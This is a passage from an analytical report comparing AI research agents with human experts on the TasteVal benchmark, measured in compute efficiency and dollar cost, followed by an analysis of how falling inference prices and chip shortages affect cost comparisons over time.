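The compute multiplier is METR's human-relative cost, x_H / x_A, with GPU-hours in place of dollars. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 GPU-hours. The model passes that score after 20 GPU-hours and finishes at 1.5. Its compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2.

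The performance multiplier compares only final scores, regardless of how quickly each side reached them. On the scoring scale, a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1. In the example, the multiplier is 1.5.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
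| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. It needed less than half the experts' compute to match them, but its final scores were only 14% better than theirs. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose eightfold and the performance multiplier rose by about 60%. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months.

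The two measures diverge because scores improve slowly late in a run, so a small lead in score can correspond to many GPU-hours. The scoring rule adds to this effect by comparing the two sides at the lower of their final scores and counting all 40 hours for the side that finished lower. Suppose a model and an expert both make nearly all their progress in the first 10 hours. If the model finishes 1% ahead, it passed the expert's final score at around hour 10, and its multiplier is 40/10 = 4. If it finishes 1% behind, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Averaging over many runs reduces these swings, but a multiplier of 2.30 still doesn't mean the research is 2.3 times as good.

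The figure for Opus 5.5 is also partly indirect. Once a model has passed the experts' best score, comparing it with them measures only how quickly it reached that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the newest models with Opus 5.0 and converted the result into expert units, using models that they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. The conversion factor varied up to ninefold between tasks, which is one reason to trust the trend more than any single multiplier. The choice of a 40-hour budget made little difference, since the figure for Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 with any budget from 10 hours upwards.

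### What the runs cost

The average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including token charges for the Researcher, the Coder and the supporting agents, and $2.50 an hour for the chip. The average expert run cost $9,123 on the same basis, with the expert's salary counted at $119 an hour. The median expert worked 67 hours, so salary made up most of that total.

Although both sides had equal experiment compute, the expert run cost about 32 times as much as the agent run. Each total includes about $100 for the chip. Without it, the expert run cost about 50 times as much.

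Even a factor of 32 understates the spending behind the human result. The human baseline is the best attempt on each task, and the 24 experts made an average of three attempts on each of the eight tasks, which together cost about $27,400 per task. The multiplier for Opus 5.5 is an average over its runs. The comparison is therefore between a typical $282 run and the best of three expert runs that together cost 97 times as much.

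### When equal compute is the right comparison

Matching GPU-hours makes sense if computing is what limits research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without computing can't find out which of their ideas work, and computing without researchers has nothing worth running. Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

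If better taste acts like extra computing, a multiplier of 2.30 raises progress by a factor of 2.30^0.45, or about 1.45, with no additional labour or chips. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 gives a factor between 1.06 and 1.94. This assumes that an advantage measured on one chip carries over to a company's research, which uses far more chips and runs many experiments in parallel. A multiplier of 2 on TasteVal means reaching a score in half the time on the same chip, which doesn't imply that the model could reach it in the same time with half as many chips.

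Whether the cost of the researcher matters depends on the cost of the experiments. The next table keeps TasteVal's other costs fixed and changes only the price of the computing:

| Computing per run | Model run | Expert run | Expert cost relative to model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (TasteVal) | $282 | $9,123 | 32 times |
| $10,000 | $10,182 | $19,023 | 1.9 times |
| $1 million | $1,000,182 | $1,009,023 | 1.01 times |

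In the last row, matching compute is practically the same as matching dollars, and a researcher who gets the same result with half the compute saves $500,000. At TasteVal's own scale, cutting compute by a factor of 2.3 saves only $57, while replacing the expert with Opus 5.5 saves more than $8,800.

### What equal dollars would buy

Giving the expert only $282 would leave $182 after paying for the chip, enough for an hour and a half of the expert's work, with nothing left for the Coder. Conversely, $9,123 would pay for 32 runs of Opus 5.5, but those runs would use 1,280 GPU-hours, so compute would no longer be equal.

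On four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against total spending, the median Opus 5.5 run consistently did better than the best human attempt and cost less. People did not catch up by spending more within the observed budgets, so Jaffe and Sherburn consider the expenditure horizon undefined on these tasks. METR's agents, by contrast, had horizons of at most $3,300 on the NanoGPT speedrun. Opus 5.5 is newer than METR's models, which probably explains part of the difference. METR's agents also began with code that people had been improving for almost two years, while TasteVal begins with a new problem and a weak solution, which leaves more easy improvements to find.

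The simplest way to spend more money is to repeat the run and keep the result with the best validation score. Jaffe and Sherburn tried this with up to three runs. Three average Opus 5.5 runs cost $846, less than a tenth of the cost of one expert run, so their test was far below equal spending. Separate runs also can't learn from each other's experiments, and the highest of 32 validation scores would be partly due to luck. A single long run could learn from all its earlier experiments, but at the usual pace it would take about two months.

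Money can also be spent on more thinking. Jaffe and Sherburn built a scaffold called ReAct-Super-Think, which stops the Researcher from going idle between experiments until it has written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment has finished. With this scaffold, Opus 5.0 was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as at its normal maximum effort, and cost 53% more. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes 1, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

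Extra reasoning could plausibly help because a Researcher who can predict the outcome of an experiment doesn't need to run it. In the Super-Think runs, Opus 5.0 often wrote down numerical predictions in advance, listed conditions for stopping an experiment early and searched the literature more widely. Its multiplier had also risen with reasoning effort in the standard scaffold, from 0.58 at low effort to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum.

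For a buyer, though, the newer Opus 5.5 was the better deal, because Super-Think cost 42% more to run and the two had statistically indistinguishable multipliers. A Super-Think run cost roughly $400, about 4% of the cost of an expert run. Extending the result to equal spending would be guesswork. If every 53% increase in cost multiplied efficiency by 1.38, a 32-fold increase would multiply it by about 14. If the true factor were at the lower end of the interval, efficiency would instead fall with every increase.

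An expert with $9,123 to spend would not choose TasteVal's conditions either. The chip accounted for about 1% of the cost of an expert run, so ten times as many GPU-hours would add only about $900 if the expert could use ten chips at once. Experts and agents would probably both score higher if they had equal budgets and could divide them freely between labour and computing. Jaffe and Sherburn think agents could perform significantly better with an expert's budget. That is likely, but nobody has measured how much better agents would do, or how much experts would gain from choosing how to spend the same amount.

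### How caching changes the cost but not the research

In preliminary experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn made a small change to the Researcher's scaffold so that it used prompt caching better. The Researcher's token charges fell about fivefold, with no difference in measured performance. They give this as an example of how much cheaper the runs could become.

If the Researcher's token charges fell fivefold, the saving would depend on its share of the bill. Of the run's $282 cost, $182 is token charges for all the agents, and the rest is for the chip. If the Researcher accounts for half of the token charges, the run would cost $209, and the expert would cost 44 times as much as the run instead of 32 times. If it accounts for all of them, the run would cost $136 and the ratio would be 67. The experiments and scores would be the same in every case. So would the compute multiplier, which is an advantage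 of measuring in GPU-hours.

Separating the Researcher from the Coder also costs money. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, token charges fell from $190 to $101 per run, and the compute multiplier was 0.80 instead of 0.84, a difference that chance could easily explain. Someone who doesn't need to measure taste separately from programming could therefore pay about half as much in token charges. The experts also had to work through the Coder, so their cost is overstated too if some of them would have been quicker writing their own code.

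### The human baseline

The baseline uses the best expert attempt on each task, so it is harder to beat than a typical expert. But the experts' work was also made harder because they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, as many researchers now would. The multiplier therefore compares a model with an expert working without that help.

The experts also had to get used to describing experiments for someone else to run. A monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their proposals per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Most of the experts' rejections were for leaving out necessary details. The rejection rate fell by 69% between the first 10 GPU-hours and the last 10. Rejections use no GPU-hours, so they do not directly affect the compute multiplier, but rewriting a proposal takes paid time. An expert who already knew the system would probably have cost less than $9,123.

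The best experts were clearly more careful than Fable 5.1 about random variation. They began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

### Clear scores and fixed problems

TasteVal's tasks are easy to score. Scoring usually takes less than 10 minutes, has little random noise and uses the same kind of data as the hidden test. Researchers at AI companies, by contrast, often have to work out for themselves how to measure progress.

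To see how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks. They told the Researcher that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, and removed the validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had the scoring function and would presumably have needed more compute without it. Still, if Opus 5.5's multiplier also halved, it would be about 1.15, close to level with the experts. Its lead in compute efficiency may therefore depend on having a clear score to aim at, but it would keep its lead in cost, since even a run that needed several times as much compute would cost far less than an expert's.

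Neither side produced fundamentally new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it labeled none of them as containing an invented component. The same was true of the experts' submissions, 72% of which combined existing techniques.

TasteVal does not test the choice of which problem to work on, and other benchmarks suggest that models are weaker at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with the preferences of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete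 approaches. A laboratory that let a model choose its problems could waste more compute on a poor choice than it saved through efficient experiments, and TasteVal's multiplier would not include that loss.

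## How falling inference prices date a cost comparison

The average Opus 5.5 run on TasteVal cost $282 at 2026 prices, and the same result will probably cost much less in 2027. An expert's pay changes far more slowly, so a ratio of agent cost to human cost goes out of date, and a reader a year later has to adjust it. The adjustment depends on the fixed-score price, the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score on a given date.

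### Following the price of one score

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks as targets. For each target, it listed the later models that reached the score at a new record-low price, and fitted an exponential trend to those prices. These are the models for GPT-4's original score on GPQA Diamond, 33%:

| Release | Model | Price per million tokens |
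|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted trend shows the price falling 40-fold per year, while the first and last prices alone give a 27-fold fall per year. Neither rate describes the price history well, because the price fell 46-fold in eleven weeks in early 2024 and then hardly changed for seven months.

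Across the targets, the yearly fall in price ranges from 9-fold to 900-fold. Prices fell slowest for scores at the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already cheap. They fell fastest for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, but that rate is estimated from only four models released within seven months. The price fell about 62-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12, which would be 900-fold if the same pace continued for a full year. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls are also the most recent and may not last.

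A bigger problem is that these are prices per token, so a model that writes ten times as many tokens to reach the same score looks no more expensive. In February 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI acknowledged that the estimate was not ideal evidence, both for this reason and because developers may have tuned cheap models to well-known benchmarks.

### Counting the whole cost of a task

Other estimates multiply the price per token by the number of tokens a model uses. WeirdML is a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems in which a model writes code and gets up to five tries. Matching GPT-4's score on it cost about 60 cents per task with GPT-4, a model from 2023, and 0.14 cents with Llama 3.3 70B in 2025. Across all score levels, the cost halved about every two months, which is six halvings, or a 64-fold fall, per year. Other reasonable ways of fitting the same data give halving times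 from 1.7 to 2.4 months, or yearly falls from 146-fold to 33-fold.

The cost of running a complete benchmark has fallen more slowly. At a fixed score, it fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on AIME and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software issues. The SWE-bench Verified estimate comes from only 13 models, and its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data do not rule out a rise in cost.

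Erol and colleagues tracked the frontier cost-of-pass on two mathematics tests. It fell 24.5-fold per year on one and 3.23-fold per year on the other, halving every 2.6 and 7.1 months respectively. The measure includes expert pay, which keeps the average cost up on a test with many problems that models can't solve, however cheap tokens become.

| What the estimate tracks | Tasks | Fall per year |
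|---|---|---|
| Price per token | Six benchmarks | 9- to 900-fold |
| Cost per task | WeirdML coding problems | About 64-fold |
| Cost of a full benchmark run | Science, mathematics, software | About 5- to 12-fold |
| Expected cost of a correct answer | Two mathematics tests | 3.23- and 24.5-fold |

The choice of starting point explains some of the spread. The first model to reach a score is often an expensive one whose developer was aiming for a record, and a cheaper model from the same company may follow within weeks. A trend that starts from the first model includes this early drop in price.

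How fast prices fall also depends on the level of the score and the choice of models. In the benchmark-run data, the price of the highest scores fell almost 32-fold a year and the price of the lowest only 1.7-fold. On GPQA Diamond, the fall is 5.3-fold among models that set a new record for score or price and 3.8-fold among all models. A buyer who picks the best available model each time gets the faster rate.

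Denain estimated in February 2026 that inference prices fall roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. This range is sensible for updating a cost comparison, with 3-fold as a cautious alternative. Rates of 40-fold and above come from short periods or from tasks that suit small models.

### Competition, hardware and algorithms

Inference prices can fall because running a model takes less computation, because chips get cheaper, or because sellers accept a smaller profit. The cause matters for forecasts because profits can only shrink so far.

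Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT FutureTech separate these causes using open-weight models. Any company with the hardware can sell access to such a model, so its lowest price should be close to the cost of running it. Using prices from 2025, they found that open-weight prices at a fixed quality fell 3- to 12-fold a year, depending on the method. They attribute much of the 100- to 1,000-fold falls in the wider market to competition and other non-technical causes.

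The benchmark-run data allow the same separation:

| Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open-weight models, without the effect of cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The last row is the estimate for algorithms, about 3-fold a year. It assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Using this newer figure lowers both estimates only slightly, to 3.1-fold.

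"Algorithms" here covers everything that gets the same quality from the same hardware for less money. Developers have trained small models to imitate large ones and built models that use only part of their network for each token. Providers have also learned to serve many customers at once more efficiently. The method can underestimate total algorithmic progress if companies with closed models have made technical advances that open-weight developers lack, because it would count those advances as competition.

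Gundlach and colleagues also found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. An agent that mostly rereads a long transcript therefore gains more from price cuts than a model that mostly writes out its reasoning.

### When an agent reaches the price of a person

Suppose an agent does a task as well as a person but costs R times as much, and the fixed-score price falls r-fold each year. If the person's price stays the same, some model will match the person on cost after

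t = log R / log r years.

An agent that costs ten times as much as a person would match the person's cost after 2.1 years if inference prices fall 3-fold a year, 1.4 years if they fall 5-fold and one year if they fall 10-fold. At a 5-fold yearly fall, overestimating the agent's cost by a factor of two delays the calculated date by only about five months.

| Yearly fall | Years to parity from 10 times human cost | Years to parity from 100 times human cost | Budget needed today to match $100 in two years |
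|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | $900 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 | $2,500 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | $10,000 |

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra cost over seven times as much per game as a human tester. If inference prices fell 5-fold each year, a model with the same score would cost as much as a human tester in a little over a year.

The formula applies only to the part of the cost that falls. Suppose a person charges $100, and the agent uses $1,000 of inference and then needs $30 of human review. Inference has to drop to $70, which takes 1.7 years if prices fall 5-fold a year, compared with 1.4 years if no review were needed. If the review costs $100 or more, the agent never reaches parity. The same limit applies to research in which experiments on rented chips make up most of the bill.

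The last column of the table shows how a fixed spending limit becomes looser as prices fall. ARC Prize has had a $10,000 limit on its public leaderboard since 2024. If prices fall 5-fold each year, a limit set in December 2024 would have to drop to $400 by December 2026 to be equally strict. Staying under $10,000 is therefore a much easier test of efficiency today than it was in 2024.

In a risk assessment, falling prices increase what an attacker can do with a given sum. If a score rises by 18 percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, as in AISI's example, and prices fall 5-fold a year at every score, the score achievable on a fixed budget rises by 18 × log₁₀ 5, or about 13 points, each year. A capability that costs $5,000 per success today would cost $100 after 2.4 years if prices fell 5-fold a year, or after 1.7 years if they fell 10-fold. An assurance that an attack costs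 more than a certain amount therefore needs a date, and the test behind it needs to be repeated before the result is old.

### Why the best scores stay expensive

The best available score has been getting more expensive, even as the price of any given score falls. On GPQA Diamond, AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the cost of running the record-holding model grew between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. For example, if the price of inference falls tenfold but the next record takes 100 times as much inference, that record costs ten times as much as the last one.

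Some of AI's apparent progress comes from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, record scores improved 48% faster than cost-adjusted scores. The difference was 12% on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on AIME.

This is the background to the exchange between Toby Ord and Denain in early 2026. Ord's earlier argument was about the hourly cost of agents on METR's tasks. His related essay was about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. He argued that this training helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs, so customers pay for the improvement every time they use the model. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but not the cost of inference. Ord also estimated that it would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more inference.

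Denain accepted that harder tasks often need more steps and that the first models to solve them can be expensive to run. He doubted the 10,000-fold figure because it comes from the slopes of two OpenAI charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers, and because training methods have probably improved since. His main objection was that Ord compared only models that were the best available at release, before the cost of matching their performance had fallen.

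His example is a score of about 27% on FrontierMath. o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to reach it in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. At that pace, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year.

Denain also imagined an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If the price fell 10-fold each year, it would be $500 after two years, or $2,000 if it fell 5-fold each year, the lower end of his range. He added that the decline could slow, since very small models may never become good agents and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

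Ord's concern survives this reply for customers who always want the newest capability. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he explained that his worry was about exploding costs, which would hardly show up on a benchmark that ignores cost. How much this slows practical use depends on both trends together. Suppose each year's record costs 3 times as much, relative to a person, as the previous one, while the price of any given score falls 5-fold a year:

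| Record set in | Cost relative to a person | Wait until parity | Reaches human cost in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 1 | None | Year 0 |
| Year 1 | 3 times | 0.7 years | Year 1.7 |
| Year 2 | 9 times | 1.4 years | Year 3.4 |
| Year 3 | 27 times | 2.0 years | Year 5.0 |

A new record arrives every year, but one becomes affordable only every 1.7 years, so affordable capability advances at about 60% of the pace of the records and falls further behind them, as Ord feared. Even if record costs rose as fast as fixed-score prices fell, affordable capability would still advance at half the pace of the records. So Denain is right that the cost of any one capability is temporary, but a buyer cannot tell from the date of a record when that capability will be practical to use.

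### Prices and shortages in late 2026

Average token prices fell sharply in 2026. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an index from the data company Silicon Data fell 54% between late May and October, from $2.07 per million tokens to under a dollar. A second index, from the spending-management company Ramp, covers what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. It fell 48% from its peak of $1.22 in late February. In September, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported a 41% fall since March in Ramp's data.

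These indexes track the average price customers pay per token, not the price of reaching a fixed score. OpenAI and Anthropic did cut prices, but customers also moved to cheaper models, and agents used more cached input, which costs less. If half of tokens cost $2 per million and half cost 50 cents, the average is $1.25. If customers switch to buying only a fifth of their tokens at $2, the average drops 36%, to 80 cents, without any change in prices. An evaluator who applied such an index to an old test result would be assuming that a cheaper model gets the same score.

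Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that token prices fell during the year while GPU rental prices rose. He attributes the fall partly to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and thinks AI will probably become more expensive to provide. According to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), which cites Nvidia's November earnings call, customers renewing multi-year rentals of older Hopper chips paid twice the original price, and rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch. DoNews produced this brief automatically, so the exact numbers need checking.

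Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) forecast a shortage, estimating that the world's capacity to run a fixed model grows about 3.4-fold a year while demand for tokens grows about 10-fold. It forecast that access to the best models would become more expensive and that ordinary users would move to smaller models that keep improving. By November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, more than the 2.6-fold growth in chips' raw computing power would suggest, but demand for chips still exceeded supply.

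So far, the chip shortage has raised chip rents without stopping the fall in token prices. Rents and token prices can't keep diverging indefinitely. If the price war ends while chips are still scarce, the price of reaching a fixed score could fall more slowly than the 3-fold a year expected from algorithmic progress alone, or rise for a time.

List prices can also differ greatly from what a customer pays. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reports that the usage available with a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost as much as $14,000 at OpenAI's prices per token. At that ratio, an agent that costs ten times as much as a person at list prices would cost only a seventh as much as the person for a subscriber who used the full allowance. We can't infer from either price what OpenAI spends to provide the service. A customer can use either price to choose between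 an agent and a person, but forecasting whether the same choice will make sense later requires knowing the provider's costs.

### Dating and re-pricing a comparison

The simplest remedy is for evaluators to publish the date, the exact model version and the number of input, cached input and output tokens, so that readers can apply new prices. Old cache prices are hard to find, though, so reconstructing the cost of an old software test may require combining current cache prices with token prices from the time of the test.

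A second remedy is to re-price old runs, but this often changes little. Companies usually don't change the price of an existing closed model and instead sell a cheaper or better one beside it. An old run that cost $50 may still cost $50 to repeat, even if a newer model can reach the same score for $10. Finding that lower figure requires running the newer model, which may also fail some tasks that the old one solved. For a model that never went on sale, re-pricing can replace one assumption with another, as it did with o3-preview.

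The third option is to cost every system at the same prices from a single date. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?*, did this for three multi-agent research systems that all ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used DeepSeek's peak prices on 23 September 2026, so the cost of a run is

(1.32 × input tokens + 3.96 × output tokens) / 1,000,000 dollars.

This removes differences unrelated to the systems, such as the hour of day or a price cut halfway through the experiments. Adding the full coordination method to one system, EvoScientist, raised the average cost from $15.44 to $51.50 and left the score at about 16 out of 100. The coordinated version used more input and output tokens, so it costs more whatever the input and output prices, unless it makes much better use of the cache.

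Other comparisons depend on the prices chosen. Liu and colleagues applied no cache discount, and they describe their figures as standardized estimates, not invoices. With both systems in their normal form, EvoScientist cost 2.2 times as much per task as Agent Laboratory. But input makes up 98% of EvoScientist's cost and 79% of Agent Laboratory's. If 90% of the input came from the cache at a tenth of the normal price, EvoScientist would cost about $3.16 per task and Agent Laboratory about $2.53, a difference of 25%.

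A common price list also works only when all the systems use the same model. Charging a small model and a large one the same price per token would hide the main reason to choose the small one. The costs in this study leave out GPT-5.5, which judged the results and has its own prices.

None of these methods updates the cost of human work. Evaluators should publish the hours people worked, their hourly pay and the date of that pay, so that readers can update this cost too. Ordinary wage growth makes little difference. If wages rise 4% a year, an agent that starts at ten times the human cost, and whose cost falls 3-fold each year, reaches parity about a month earlier than it would with constant wages. If competition from agents instead pushes pay for the task down by 20% a year, the agent reaches parity about six months later than it would with constant wages.

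AI assistance could have a larger effect because it reduces the hours a person needs. If each year's assistants saved as much time over the previous year's as Fable 5 saved over Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot study, the human cost of a fixed result would fall 1.8-fold a year, ignoring what the assistants cost. An agent that starts at ten times the human cost, and whose price falls 5-fold a year, would then take 2.3 years to match the human cost instead of 1.4.
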